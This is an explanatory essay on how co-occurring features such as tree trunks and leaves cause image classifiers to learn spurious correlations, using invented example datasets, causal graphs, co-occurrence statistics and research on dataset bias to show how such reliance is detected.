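# Spurious correlations in image datasets: how things that appear together, such as tree trunks and leaves, confound what a network learns, and how causal analysis detects it

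## The tree-and-leaves example and the terms it needs

An image classifier is a program that assigns a photograph to a category, such as "tree" or "non-tree". Most classifiers are neural networks, which learn from examples and sometimes rely on the wrong part of the picture. *The Multiple Dimensions of Spuriousness in Machine Learning* (Bell and Wang, 2024) recounts two well-known cases from 2018. People mostly photograph cows on pasture and camels in the desert, so a network trained on such photographs was liable to mistake a cow on sand for a camel. Another network, meant to find pneumonia in chest X-rays, had learned to use a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image. The token's position varies between hospitals. Both networks relied on what researchers call spurious correlations, which are links that hold in the training data but not in other images the network should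 handle.

A tree classifier can go wrong in the same way. If every trunk in the training photographs appears with leaves, the network can learn to recognise trees by their leaves, and the mistake may go unnoticed until it is given photographs of bare trees in winter.

Training begins with photographs that people have labelled. In supervised learning, as *Communications of the ACM* describes it, an algorithm takes in a large collection of inputs paired with the right outputs and produces a model that predicts the output for a new input. For the tree classifier, the input is a grid of pixels and the output is a number between 0 and 1, the network's probability for "tree". A loss function turns each prediction into a penalty, which is small when the probability is close to the label and large when the network is confidently wrong. The algorithm averages the penalty over a batch of photographs,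 computes which small change to each of the network's internal weights would lower that average, makes the changes and moves on to the next batch. *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Ye, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) gives the standard name for this, empirical risk minimisation. Every photograph has the same weight in the average, so a hundred unusual ones among ten thousand have little effect on it. A correct prediction also lowers the average by the same amount whether the network used the leaves or the whole tree.

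### Where the example comes from

The tree-and-leaves example comes from a comment on *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc* (2022), a post by the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth. In the post, Wentworth disputes the common belief that causal models of the kind Judea Pearl made famous are easy to interpret and neural networks are not. He uses a diagram of a wet pavement as his example. The season affects both the rain and the use of the sprinkler, either of which can wet the pavement, and a wet pavement is slippery. The diagram is easy to follow, but Wentworth argues that the mathematics doesn't depend on the words "rain" and "sprinkler". The same equations could describe how room temperature and exercise affect his sleep. If random strings replaced the names, the model would keep all its content, but a reader could no longer tell what it was about.

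So the interpretation comes from the labels. For Wentworth, interpretability means connecting the quantities inside a model to things outside it, and a causal model starts out no closer to that than a neural network does. A node named "tree" may fail to track trees, just as a neuron may. Checking either one means ignoring its name and finding out what it responds to.

The argument is convincing about names but less convincing about the comparison in the post's title. A later review objects that the title is too strong, because a causal model that needs five unlabelled quantities for a job is obviously easier to interpret than a network that needs five thousand. If the causal model needs a trillion and the network a quadrillion, neither is easy to interpret.

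One commenter objected to treating neural networks and causal mathematics as rivals. Networks fit complicated functions automatically, which causal mathematics cannot do. Causal mathematics has the notion of "screening off", roughly one variable making another redundant, which ordinary machine learning lacks. The commenter therefore proposed fitting a network first, then applying causal analysis to its features to see which ones matter and which make others redundant. The commenter noted that this takes several models on different sets of variables. Another reader doubted that anyone would care whether one pixel screens off some node deep in the network, and the commenter replied with the tree example. If a trained network has one representation that seems to correspond to trunks and another that seems to correspond to leaves, and the leaf representation predicts "tree" while the trunk representation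 hardly does, it would be useful to know whether leaves are screening trunks off. That could happen if trunks never appeared without leaves in the training images. The commenter granted that this analysis doesn't show which representation deserves the name "trunk", so Wentworth's problem remains unsolved.

The thread has a second tree detector, a hand-written one that looks for green pixels. Its inventor pointed out that anyone can predict it will fail in deciduous forests in autumn and winter, and concluded that it is interpretable but not robust. A reply disputed that it was even interpretable, arguing that if the quantity stops tracking trees in autumn, then reading it as a tree detector was a misinterpretation from the start. The inventor answered that all systems have a range of inputs for which people intend them, and that a tree detector that works only in daylight is perfectly usable.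 The green-pixel detector's reliance on color is visible in its code, whereas people have to investigate a trained network to find what it relies on.

### Two invented sets of photographs

The commenter gave no numbers, so the two sets below are invented. Set A represents the commenter's situation, and Set B adds 200 awkward photographs to Set A.

| Group | Trunk visible | Leaves visible | Label | Set A (invented) | Set B (invented) |
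|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole trees | yes | yes | tree | 4,000 | 4,000 |
| Tree canopies | no | yes | tree | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Bare winter trees | yes | no | tree | 0 | 100 |
| Hedges | no | yes | non-tree | 0 | 100 |
| Other non-trees | no | no | non-tree | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Total | | | | 10,000 | 10,200 |

A feature is either a property of an image, such as visible leaves, or the quantity inside a network that tracks this property. Wentworth warns that the two can differ. Two features co-occur when they appear in the same image more often than they would if they were independent. In Set A, 40% of the photographs show a trunk and 50% show leaves. If the two were independent, about 2,000 photographs would show both, but 4,000 do.

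Leaves are also a proxy feature, which predicts the label in the training images but may not indicate the class in other images. The rule "call it a tree if leaves are visible" gets all of Set A right. On Set B it gets 10,000 of 10,200 right, or 98%, but the 200 errors include every bare tree and every hedge.

To detect this kind of failure, researchers group the images by label and combination of features, then report worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the group where the classifier does worst. The leaf rule's worst-group accuracy on Set B is 0%. *Spurious Tool Use* (2026) studies AI agents that pick the wrong software tool because of an irrelevant cue in the question. It forms groups from labels and attributes in the same way, and measures reliance on the cue by the gap between worst-group and average risk.

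### The causal graph

A causal graph has a node for each variable and an arrow from one node to another wherever the first has a direct causal effect on the second; *The Trap of Trajectory* (2026) uses the same definition to study the memory of AI agents. The graph for the tree classifier starts in the scene. Whether a tree stands there, what season it is, and how the photographer frames the shot together determine whether a trunk and leaves are visible. Season acts on the leaves only. Trunk and leaves then determine the image, and the image determines the network's prediction:

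tree, framing → trunk; tree, framing, season → leaves; trunk, leaves → image → prediction

Another arrow runs from the tree to the label. The graph is a simplification, because real images also contain bark, sky and lamp posts.

The arrow from tree to leaves raises a small philosophical problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Probabilistic Causation* (1997) sets out the usual assumption that a cause and its effect must be distinct and that neither can be part of the other, but leaves are part of a tree. The arrow is legitimate only because the variable is "leaves are visible in the photograph", which is a fact about the photograph and not a part of the tree.

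The trunk's own effect on the prediction runs from trunk to image to prediction. A second path runs from the trunk back to the tree, then to the leaves, the image and the prediction. This is a back-door path, which *On the definition of a confounder* (VanderWeele and Shpitser, 2013) defines as a path that begins with an arrow pointing into the variable whose effect is being studied. Another back-door path runs through framing. Because of these paths, trunks are associated with "tree" predictions even in a network that doesn't use trunks at all. The leaf rule, for example, doesn't use trunks, yet on Set A it answers "tree" for 100% of the photographs with a trunk and about 17% of those without one (1,000 of 6,000).

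Confounding is an association between two variables that comes, wholly or partly, from a common cause and not from one variable affecting the other. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (Steinmann et al., 2024) recommends keeping the word "confounder" for the common cause, and notes that many machine-learning papers use it for the misleading feature itself, which here would be the leaves. In the paper's example, a classifier tells waterbirds from landbirds by the background, and the confounder is the bird's own characteristics, which determine both where it lives and which kind it is. By the same reasoning, the confounders here are the tree and the framing. The leaves don't cause the trunk to appear, since an oak without leaves still has a trunk.

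Some published definitions of "confounder" depart from the stricter usage and include the leaves. VanderWeele and Shpitser collect six candidate definitions from the statistical literature, and one of them admits any variable that blocks a back-door path, provided that the variable is not itself an effect of the exposure. Leaves meet that condition. They also meet the definition the two prefer, on which a confounder belongs to some minimal set of variables that is enough to remove the confounding, because in this small graph leaves alone are enough. Calling the leaves a confounder is therefore defensible, but the word then covers both the source of an association and a variable one can hold fixed to remove it. For the tree classifier these are different variables, which is useful because an investigator can hold the leaves fixed without changing the tree.

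### Sorting photographs and changing them

One way to hold leaves fixed is to sort the photographs by whether they show leaves and compare within each group. This comparison tests for screening off, a term from a 1956 book by Hans Reichenbach. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines C as screening A off from E if P(E | A and C) = P(E | C). In other words, once we know C, also knowing A doesn't change the probability of E. For example, a falling barometer predicts a storm, but the reading doesn't improve the prediction if we already know that the atmospheric pressure has dropped.

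Leaves screen off trunks from the label in Set A. Among photographs with leaves, 100% are trees, whether or not a trunk is visible. Among photographs without leaves there are no trunks at all, so there is nothing to compare. In Set B the screening fails. Leaves with a trunk still mean a tree every time, but leaves without a trunk mean a tree in only 1,000 of 1,100 cases, about 91%, and among the leafless photographs the trunk settles the matter entirely. (Exact proportions make this look easy; testing it on a real sample is harder.)

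Reichenbach noticed that screening off typically arises when C lies on the causal route from A to E or when C is a common cause of both. The leaves in Set A fit neither arrangement, since they do not lie between trunk and label and cause neither of them. They screen off the trunk only because, in this collection, leaves appear exactly when a tree does. Two hundred photographs are enough to break that match, so the screening off in Set A is not a reliable guide to causal structure.

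In Set A, the trunk on its own predicts "tree" very well, since 100% of photographs with a trunk are trees, against 17% of those without. The original comment was therefore slightly wrong to suggest that the trunk might predict "tree" poorly because leaves screen it off. Leaves remove only the trunk's additional contribution to the prediction once leaves are known. If a network's trunk representation predicts "tree" badly even by itself, screening off is not the explanation, and a likelier one is that the representation does not track trunks.

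The other way to hold leaves fixed is to edit the photographs. This is an intervention, which sets one variable while leaving the others alone. *Informativeness and Invariance* (Eisenstein, 2022) describes the variable as "surgically set" to its value. Setting leaves to absent is written do(leaves = 0), and it differs from selecting images that happen to lack leaves. In Set A, none of the leafless photographs shows a tree, but if the leaves are erased from all 10,000 photographs, 5,000 are still photographs of trees, because editing a picture doesn't change the plant that was photographed.

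Once leaves are known, the trunk doesn't help predict the true label in Set A, but it does in Set B. This is a fact about the data. Whether the trunk changes the network's output when leaves are held fixed is a separate question about the model, and counting photographs in Set A cannot answer it. For example, the leaf rule and a second rule, "call it a tree if a trunk or leaves are visible", both label every photograph in Set A correctly, so training on Set A gives no reason to prefer either. They differ on a bare oak, which the leaf rule labels "non-tree" and the second rule labels "tree". The trunk's effect can also depend on whether leaves are held present or absent. Under the second rule, adding or removing a trunk changes the answer only when leaves are absent.

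*UNMASK* (2026), a method for text classifiers, makes the same separation. It first searches the training data for attributes that correlate with a label, then uses causal analysis to test which of them the trained model relies on. The method allows for the possibility that the model relies on far fewer attributes than the search finds.

### Are leaves "spurious" at all?

It seems odd to call leaves a spurious cue for trees, since the two are closely related, unlike the metal token and pneumonia. Whether the label fits depends on what "spurious" means, and the term is used loosely. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) equates reliance on spurious correlations with the Clever Hans effect, named after a horse that seemed to understand human language but was reading its questioners' faces. It also uses "confounding signals" for much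 the same thing.

The broadest sense of "spurious correlation" is purely statistical. *UNMASK* counts a label and an attribute as spuriously correlated whenever the attribute changes the probability of the label. Leaves qualify because they raise the probability of "tree" in Set A from 50% to 100%, and trunks qualify too. Any useful feature would also meet this definition, so it is best used to list features that might be spurious.

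Statisticians usually define "spurious" in causal terms. Bell and Wang give the textbook meaning as a correlation that comes from coincidence or a third variable, with neither of the two correlated things causing the other. By this definition the link between leaves and the label is spurious, because a photograph of a tree still shows a tree after the leaves are erased. But the trunk's link to the label is spurious too, because in the causal graph the tree itself causes the label and nothing visible in the image does. If every feature in the image is spurious, the definition can't help us choose between them. One could redraw the graph so that a person looks at the image and assigns the label based on what is visible. Leaves then do affect the label, and the botanist is partly right. Eisenstein discusses the same choice for text and finds that the direction of causation is often debatable.

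The robustness sense of "spurious" depends on how two collections of images differ, not on causes. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) calls features "core" if their distribution within each class is the same in training and test data, and "spurious" if it differs. For a network trained on Set A and tested on photographs taken in January, leaves are highly spurious because a much smaller share of the trees in the test photographs have them.

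The causal and robustness senses often agree because, as Eisenstein explains, a correlation with no causal relation behind it is more likely to break when the setting changes. But they can disagree, as in Bell and Wang's example of tides and moonlight, which rise and fall together because both depend on the phase of the moon. Neither causes the other, so the correlation is spurious in the causal sense. Yet it is stable, and we can use either to predict the other.

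*Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (Joshi, Pan and He, 2022) distinguishes two kinds of feature that researchers had called "spurious". Some are irrelevant to the label, as a director's name is to whether a film review is favourable. Others are necessary but not sufficient, like the word "not", which doesn't settle the meaning of a sentence but can't be ignored when working it out. The paper separates the two kinds with two counterfactual probabilities. The probability of necessity is the chance that the label would change if someone removed the feature from an example that has both the feature and the label. The probability of sufficiency is the chance that adding the feature to an example with neither would produce the label. A feature is spurious to the extent that it is not sufficient, and spurious features may be either irrelevant or necessary.

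Suppose we erase the leaves from the 5,000 tree photographs in Set A and ask someone to label the results. If this person still recognises the 4,000 whole trees by their trunks but finds nothing to recognise in the 1,000 canopies, the probability of necessity is 1,000 in 5,000, or 0.2. To estimate the probability of sufficiency, we paint leaves into the 5,000 non-trees. A car park with leaves on it is still a car park, so this probability is close to zero. Leaves are therefore spurious by this definition, but in two different ways. In a photograph of a whole oak they are neither necessary nor sufficient, like the director's name, while in a photograph of a canopy they are necessary but not sufficient, like "not".

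The distinction affects what happens when a feature is removed. In 2022, Joshi and colleagues removed a necessary feature from the internal representation of the language model RoBERTa-large, and accuracy on the hardest group fell sharply. Removing an irrelevant feature (a planted "!!") made no significant difference. Although this experiment used text, a tree classifier with no access to leaves would probably do badly on canopies. More recent work does not always make the distinction. *Probing the Probes* (2025) calls a feature spurious if it predicts a concept without being causally necessary for it. Under that definition, the answer for the oak is the opposite of the answer for the canopy.

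Bell and Wang doubt that any definition will settle such cases from the data alone. They surveyed 200 machine-learning papers, analysed 65 of them closely, and found that researchers seldom apply the causal test. Researchers usually object to a correlation because it is irrelevant to the task, fails to generalise, is not one a human would use, or does harm. Leaves are relevant to trees, and people use them to recognise trees. But the correlation between the two fails to generalise, and whether it does harm depends on what the classifier is for.

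Bell and Wang observe that if a correlation had to hold in every possible collection of images, every correlation would count as spurious. Somebody therefore has to specify which images the network should handle, which was the point of the green-pixel detector's inventor's remark about daylight. If a classifier will only ever see whole trees and canopies in July, with no hedges, the leaf rule is a good rule and isn't spurious. If the classifier must also handle images from January, the same rule, with the same weights, is faulty because it relies on leaves alone, although the botanist is right that leaves are good evidence of a tree.

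## Counting what appears together in an image dataset

An investigator can learn a good deal about a classifier's likely faults from its training photographs, before examining the network. The investigator chooses candidate features, labels every photograph for each one, cross-tabulates the labels with the class, and looks for combinations that rarely or never occur.

### Choosing and labelling the features

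Candidates include parts of the object (trunk, leaves, branches), its usual neighbours (grass, benches, sky) and traces of how the picture was made, such as a watermark. The list has to be short because each added feature doubles the number of combinations. Trunk, leaves and label make eight cells; the invented Set A fills three of them and the invented Set B fills five. Ten features and a label make 2,048 cells, so even 10,000 photographs spread evenly would average fewer than five per cell. Most counts therefore cover one pair at a time.

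Labelling by hand is slow but reliable. COCO is a collection of everyday photographs in which people have marked 80 kinds of object, which gives 3,160 pairs to count. A segmentation model, which outlines objects in an image, can do some of the labelling instead. In *Stranger Things*, Gairola, Xie and colleagues (2026) annotated artificial scenes with a model that finds an object from a short prompt such as "a giraffe". A captioning model needs no list of objects in advance. In *BiasEdit*, Seo, Park and colleagues (2026) used a vision-language model (a network that takes in images and produces text) to list keywords for each photograph, such as "male", "tie" and "glasses" for a picture of a doctor.

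However, captions leave things out. "A large oak in a park" mentions neither trunk nor leaves. *ConceptScope* (Choi and Lim, 2025) tested caption-based labels on six annotated datasets. The better of two captioning models averaged 0.58 on the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both false alarms and misses. One recurring fault was vague wording, such as "pattern" instead of "dotted pattern".

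Labelling errors distort the smallest cells most. If a labelling model misses the leaves in 2% of Set A's 4,000 whole trees, the table will show 80 bare trees that don't exist, almost as many as the 100 real ones in Set B. Every photograph in a small cell is worth checking by eye.

### Reading the table

In Set A, all 4,000 photographs with a trunk also show leaves, so P(leaves | trunk) = 1. Of the 5,000 photographs with leaves, 4,000 show a trunk, so P(trunk | leaves) = 0.8. Both numbers are needed because only the first shows that trunks never appear without leaves. The two features appear together twice as often as they would by chance.

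The chance ratio is awkward for comparing pairs, since rare features can reach much higher ratios than common ones. Gairola and colleagues use normalised pointwise mutual information (NPMI) instead. For features i and j it is

NPMI(i, j) = log [ p(i, j) / (p(i) p(j)) ] / −log p(i, j)

where p(i, j) is the share of images that contain both. The score is 0 when the two are independent, 1 when neither appears without the other, and negative when they meet less often than chance would have it. In COCO, toasters and microwaves score high and toasters and cars score low. Toasters and giraffes never meet, which leaves the formula undefined because it calls for the logarithm of zero. For trunk and leaves in Set A the score is log 2 / −log 0.4, or 0.76.

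| Measure | Set A (invented) | Set B (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| P(leaves given trunk) | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| P(trunk given leaves) | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Co-occurrence relative to chance | 2.00 | 1.95 |
| NPMI of trunk and leaves | 0.76 | 0.71 |
| Photographs with a trunk and no leaves | 0 | 100 (about 1%) |

The measures of association are almost the same for both sets, although Set B contains bare trees and Set A contains none. Someone who ranks pairs by NPMI without looking at the cells would treat the sets as nearly the same.

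An empty cell can also be an accident of a small sample. We can check this by calculating E, the number of photographs the cell would hold if the features were independent. The chance of finding none is roughly e to the power −E, which is 14% when E is 2 and less than one in 20,000 when E is 10. For set A's empty cell, E is 2,000. Gairola and colleagues ran this check on the pairs that never appear together in COCO and found that E was at least 10 for 85% of them.

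Seo and colleagues automate the search for the feature most closely tied to each class. Their procedure first keeps the attributes that make the class more probable. Rare attributes pass this test too easily, because an attribute that appears in only one photograph, such as snow, predicts that photograph's class perfectly. The procedure therefore picks the remaining attribute with the highest mutual information, which measures how much knowing whether the attribute is present reduces uncertainty about the class, on average. In Set A, one snowy tree would supply about 0.0001 bits, while trunks supply 0.61 bits and leaves supply 1 bit, enough to determine the label. The procedure would pick leaves in Set A and also in Set B, where leaves supply 0.86 bits and trunks supply 0.62.

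That feature is the right one to suspect here, but a high score doesn't make a feature spurious. Seo and colleagues have to remove the keyword that names the class, because "tree" would otherwise always score highest.

### Why an empty cell matters

To compare photographs with and without a trunk while holding leaves fixed, we need both kinds among the leafy photographs and both among the leafless ones. In causal inference, this condition is called positivity. Set A violates it because P(trunk | no leaves) = 0. The set has no photographs of bare trunks, so the share of trees among them is undefined.

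Suppose one client wants bare trunks labelled "tree", and another, who is counting living trees in a region full of dead ones, wants them labelled "non-tree". Set A is the same for both clients, so no statistic computed on it can determine which label a bare trunk should get. A regression on Set A can still predict a label for bare trunks, but that prediction comes from the form of the equation, for example from an assumption that a trunk adds as much to the prediction without leaves as with them.

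More photographs of the same kind, such as a million pictures taken in July, would leave the cell empty, but photographs from elsewhere may fill it. Gairola and colleagues took a set of pairs that never appear together in COCO and looked for them in Objects365, a collection of 1.7 million images. There, 36.4% of the pairs were missing too, but the rest appeared. Objects365 is both larger than COCO and separately collected, and the comparison doesn't show which of these explains the result.

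When a cell contains only a few images, the classifier's error rate on them is hard to estimate. If an investigator sets aside a tenth of Set B for testing, the test set will contain about ten bare trees. A classifier that gets all ten right could still have a true error rate on bare trees as high as 26%, at the 95% confidence level. These are limits of the data, and an investigator can still give the trained network a picture of a bare oak and record its output.

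### Where co-occurrence comes from

Some things appear together in photographs because they occur together in the world. Trees grow both trunks and leaves, so no way of collecting photographs will make the two independent. Other co-occurrence comes from where photographers take their pictures. Choi and Lim estimate that about 75% of the leatherback sea turtles in ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, are on beaches and only 15% are underwater. The species spends nearly all its life at sea, but photographers are mostly on the beach.

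Where the collectors look also influences which things appear together in a dataset. ImageNet's pictures came from search engines, and other large datasets draw on the photo-sharing site Flickr or on Wikipedia. A search for "tree" finds pictures that somebody described with that word, so it may miss a photo of a bare oak that the photographer might well have described as "winter" instead.

Then someone decides which images to keep. *What Makes ImageNet Look Unlike LAION* (2023) studies this step by rebuilding ImageNet from LAION, a huge collection of captioned web images, choosing pictures by their text alone. In the paper's causal graph for this method, the selection can affect the images only through what the text conveys. ImageNet's graph also has an arrow from the image to the decision, and the paper uses this arrow to explain why pictures within an ImageNet class are more alike than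 those in the rebuilt version. For trees, this would mean that a person checks each candidate and discards those that don't look much like a tree, which in practice may be the bare ones.

Chaibub Neto (2020), in *Causality-aware counterfactual confounding adjustment for feature representations learned by deep models*, gives a causal diagram that covers all such choices:

animal → image ← background
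animal → selection ← background

The selection variable is 1 for photographs in the database and 0 for the rest, so users of the database see only photographs with a value of 1. Looking only at cases with one value of a common effect creates an association between its causes. If a database includes cows on grass and camels on sand but leaves out the other combinations, the background identifies the animal within the database, even if the two were unrelated outside it.

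Chaibub Neto imagines one database with images of cows from French farms and camels from Middle Eastern deserts, and another with cows from semi-arid African grassland and camels from the Sahara. The grassland is beige in the dry season, so background and animal are less strongly linked in the second database. A causal diagram could equally show place as a common cause of animal and background. Either way, the practical advice would be to collect images from more places.

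In the tree example, the tree itself explains why trunk and leaves usually appear together. But oaks stand leafless for months, so it doesn't explain why none of the 4,000 trunks is bare. A selection variable can explain that, for instance if every photograph was taken in summer. Ye and colleagues also list sampling noise as a source of spurious correlations, because two features can coincide by chance in a small collection, but chance is very unlikely to leave a cell empty when it should hold 2,000.

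### How much of this structure real datasets contain

In 2011 Antonio Torralba and Alexei Efros proposed a test called "Name That Dataset". They trained a support vector machine (a simpler kind of classifier than a neural network) on basic image measurements to tell which of 12 datasets a picture came from, and it did well above chance (recounted in Saleknia and Sabokrou, *What Are We Really Measuring?*, 2026). This should have been hard if the datasets were fair samples of the visual world. Torralba and Efros also found that a model trained to recognise cars in one dataset often did poorly on the cars in another.

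Dataset builders spent the following decade trying to make their datasets more varied. In *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, Liu and He (2024) repeated the test on three very large web collections, YFCC, CC and DataComp. They trained a network on a million images from each and tested it on 10,000 others from each. It identified the correct source for 84.7% of the test images, compared with 33.3% for guessing. Twenty volunteers with machine-learning backgrounds, who could browse the training images without a time limit, averaged 45.4%. As a control, Liu and He randomly split a single dataset into three. When the training set was small enough, a network could memorise which part each image belonged to, but it did no better than chance on new images. The real datasets must therefore differ in some regular way.

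The accuracy figure doesn't reveal what the difference is. Zeng, Yin and Liu (2024), in *Understanding Bias in Large-Scale Visual Datasets*, stripped the images down and trained a fresh network on what remained. Against 82.0% for full images in their shorter training run, they obtained:

| What remained of each image | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Outlines of objects, without names | 73.2% |
| Map of which kind of thing each pixel shows | 69.8% |
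| One-sentence caption | 63.8% |
| Boxes with object names | 61.9% |
| Average colour only | 48.5% |

Saleknia and Sabokrou argue that much of the 84.7% accuracy is unrelated to what the images show. The three collections hold images of different original sizes, and shrinking them all to one size leaves faint traces that a network can detect. When they gave a trained network 1,000 meaningless textures made at 100 by 100 pixels, a size common in DataComp, it assigned 808 of them to DataComp. They then grouped real images by content, using features from the network DINOv2 and no dataset labels, and the groups matched the sources only 46.95% of the time.

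The resizing experiment is persuasive, but the low grouping score is weaker evidence. A grouping method finds the largest differences among images, such as dogs against buildings, and can miss a smaller difference that separates the datasets. When Saleknia and Sabokrou trained a simple classifier on the same DINOv2 features, it reached 66.91% accuracy. Zeng and colleagues still reached 63.8% using only captions, which discard the pixels where resizing traces would lie. The content of these datasets seems to differ considerably, though by less than 84.7% suggests. But a dataset that merely has more dogs would be easy to identify, whether or not its dogs always appear with the same things.

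Gairola and colleagues studied something closer to the tree problem. For each of COCO's 80 categories, they ranked the other categories by NPMI and took roughly the top fifth as typical partners and the bottom fifth as atypical ones. They then compared how well models recognised the object in test images that contained typical partners but no atypical ones, and in images with the reverse. Every model did worse with atypical partners. The drop ranged from 5.4 percentage points for Co-DINO, a detector, to 11.0 for OpenCLIP, which was trained on about two billion captioned images. When they ranked the partners by Objects365's counts instead, the gap shrank by 0.5 to 3.9 points but remained in every model they rechecked.

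Photographs of odd combinations might be harder to recognize for some other reason, such as clutter, and some pairs never appear together in COCO, so the team generated scenes artificially. On an early version of these scenes, people named the main object correctly 98.3% of the time when it stood alone and 97.3% of the time when it stood beside things it never accompanies in COCO. The accuracy of a fine-tuned DINOv3 model fell from 98.0% to 67.0%. Since people could still name the objects, poor rendering is not a good explanation for the model's failures.

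### Finding candidates nobody listed

Cross-tabulation only tests features that somebody thought to include. *ConceptScope* instead builds its list of features from the images. Choi and Lim train a sparse autoencoder on the internal representations that CLIP, a widely used vision-language model, produces for ImageNet. The autoencoder is a small network that learns to reconstruct each representation using only a few units from a very large set. Many of these units come to respond to one recognisable thing, such as sand or a turtle's shell.

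For each class, *ConceptScope* then measures how CLIP's confidence in the class changes when the image region where a unit is active is masked, and when only that region is kept. Units that strongly affect that confidence are "target" concepts, and the rest are "context". Context that is unusually strong in images of the class is a "bias" concept. The method found an average of 2.45 bias concepts per class across the datasets, including necklaces with mannequins and New York City with ice rinks. It scored 0.72 on the six annotated datasets where captions scored 0.58.

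*ConceptScope* might still miss the fault in the tree classifier, because it looks for misleading surroundings and leaves are part of the tree. If masking the leaves sharply lowers CLIP's confidence in "tree", which seems likely for a canopy, the method will classify leaves as "target" and never report them as a bias. Choi and Lim also acknowledge that it can find only what CLIP represents, and that its masks are coarse.

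*S²COPE* (2026) analysed 29,967 images of skin lesions, some of which contain the coloured patches that doctors use for calibration. These patches appear mostly with benign lesions. Without being prompted about patches, the method produced concepts such as "green circular patch", and filtering on its concepts identified the images with patches at 95.5% precision and 83.4% recall. *SPELUNKA* (2026) uses captions and a language model to propose unexpected associations in vision-language models, without labelled groups.

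*"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (2026) combines the count with an analysis of the network. It flags a concept that the network relies on heavily for a class but that seldom appears with that class in a broader pool of images. The pool draws on three datasets to avoid inheriting the bias of any single one. If all three consist mainly of summer photographs, however, leaves will appear with most trees and the method won't flag them.

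### Whether statistics alone can separate an object from its context

The counts so far are symmetrical, so they can't show whether the presence of a trunk causes the presence of leaves or the reverse. In *Discovering Causal Signals in Images*, Lopez-Paz, Nishihara and colleagues (2016) asked whether subtler statistics could reveal the direction. They divided features into those that cause an object to be in a scene, as a road does for a car, and those whose presence the object causes, such as a car's wheels. They called the second kind "anticausal" and predicted that these features would tend to lie on the object itself.

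The method relies on an asymmetry that cause and effect can leave in a scatterplot. Suppose y equals a straight-line function of x plus noise, and x and the noise are independent and evenly spread over a limited range. If the cause, x, is on the horizontal axis, the vertical spread of the points is the same everywhere, but if the axes are swapped, the spread varies. Lopez-Paz and colleagues trained a network on artificial scatterplots whose causal direction they knew. It then identified the right direction for 79% of a hundred real cause-and-effect pairs from other fields.

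They applied it to 20 kinds of object in COCO. For each kind, they plotted the scores of 512 features from an image network against a classifier's score for the object, and picked out the most strongly causal 1% and anticausal 1%, about five features each. To test how much a feature depended on the object, they blacked out the object and measured how much the feature's score changed. The anticausal features depended on the object more than the causal ones did in all 20 categories, and in 16 when they used the top 20% of features instead. This pattern did not appear when they used ordinary correlation. They found no consistent link between causal features and the surroundings.

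Lopez-Paz and colleagues put the probability of getting 20 out of 20 by chance at about one in a million. This estimate treats the categories as independent coin tosses, but they share the same 512 features and many of the same photographs, so the true probability is higher. The method also assumes that no hidden common cause or selection produces the association, and the team say they had no control over either in these images. Lopez-Paz reports the same experiment in his thesis, *From Dependence to Causation* (2016), and says that using such signals for robust recognition needs further research.

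The result may help distinguish a cow from its pasture. It is much less useful for the tree classifier, because trunk and leaves are both parts of the tree, so both would count as anticausal and both lie inside the object's outline. The method also needs graded scores, because the asymmetry appears in the shape of a scatterplot, but Set A records only whether each feature is present.

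## Why a network relies on one of two features that appear together

When trunks and leaves always appear together in the training photographs, either feature predicts the label equally well. Training still produces a particular set of weights, and a small calculation shows which feature the network relies on more.

### A classifier with two features

If we remove the 1,000 canopies from Set A and use equal numbers of trees and non-trees, every tree has both a trunk and leaves, and every non-tree has neither. We can train a logistic classifier on this set instead of a full network. It multiplies each feature by a weight, adds the results to get a score, and converts the score into a probability. An image with a positive score is classified as a tree.

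Suppose the leaves enter the classifier as L = 3 when present and −3 when absent, and the trunk as T = 1 or −1. These strengths are invented, but leaves might well give the stronger signal, since they often fill more of the picture. If y is 1 for a tree and −1 for a non-tree, then

score = uL + vT

loss = log(1 + e^(−y × score))

where u and v are the weights. Both start at zero. For each photograph, a step of gradient descent adds ηgyL to u and ηgyT to v, where η is the step size and g is the probability that the classifier currently gives to the wrong answer. Since yL is 3 and yT is 1 in every photograph, the leaf weight always grows three times as fast. After any number of steps the weights are 3k and k, for some positive k that grows during training.

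The network multiplies each weight by its input, so the strength of the signal affects the score a second time. Leaves contribute 9k to the score of a whole tree, and the trunk contributes k.

| Photograph | From leaves | From trunk | Score | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole tree | 9k | k | 10k | tree |
| Canopy | 9k | −k | 8k | tree |
| Bare tree | −9k | k | −8k | non-tree |
| Neither feature | −9k | −k | −10k | non-tree |

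The classifier rejects the bare tree, and further training only makes it more confident. A classifier that used the trunk alone would fit the training photographs equally well and would accept the bare tree, but gradient descent starting from zero weights doesn't produce that classifier.

The trunk still has some effect on the score, even though it adds no information about the label in these photographs once the presence or absence of leaves is known. Removing the trunk from a whole tree lowers the score from 10k to 8k.

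Putting the canopies back favours the leaves even more, because 1,000 trees without a trunk push the trunk weight down. On the full Set A, the trunk weight levels off at about 1.1 while the leaf weight keeps growing, so the trunk's share of the score shrinks towards zero. The 200 awkward photographs in Set B make little difference in the first step, when the leaf weight grows 3.6 times as fast as the trunk weight, compared with 3.75 times on Set A.

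### Features that are easy to extract

We chose the strengths in the calculation ourselves. A real network starts from pixels, and a feature's strength depends on how easily the network can extract it. Networks tend to learn features that a simple function can compute, which researchers call "simplicity bias".

Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, studied this bias with a dataset of artificial images called Trifeature. Each image shows one of ten shapes in one of ten colours with one of ten textures, at a random position and angle. The dataset has 100 versions of every combination, or 100,000 images in total. They trained two convolutional networks, AlexNet and ResNet-50, on samples in which two of the features matched perfectly. For example, every triangle might be red and every red object a triangle, while texture varied independently. A network could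 then get every label right by using either of the two matched features alone.

To test what each network had learned, a simple linear classifier, called a probe, was trained to recover a feature from the frozen network's internal activity. When colour and shape matched in the training images, the probe recovered colour from AlexNet almost perfectly and shape much less well. When shape and texture matched, it recovered shape better than texture. The features ranked in the same order for ResNet-50. In some layers of AlexNet, the less recoverable feature was even harder to recover than before training, although that feature predicted the label perfectly.

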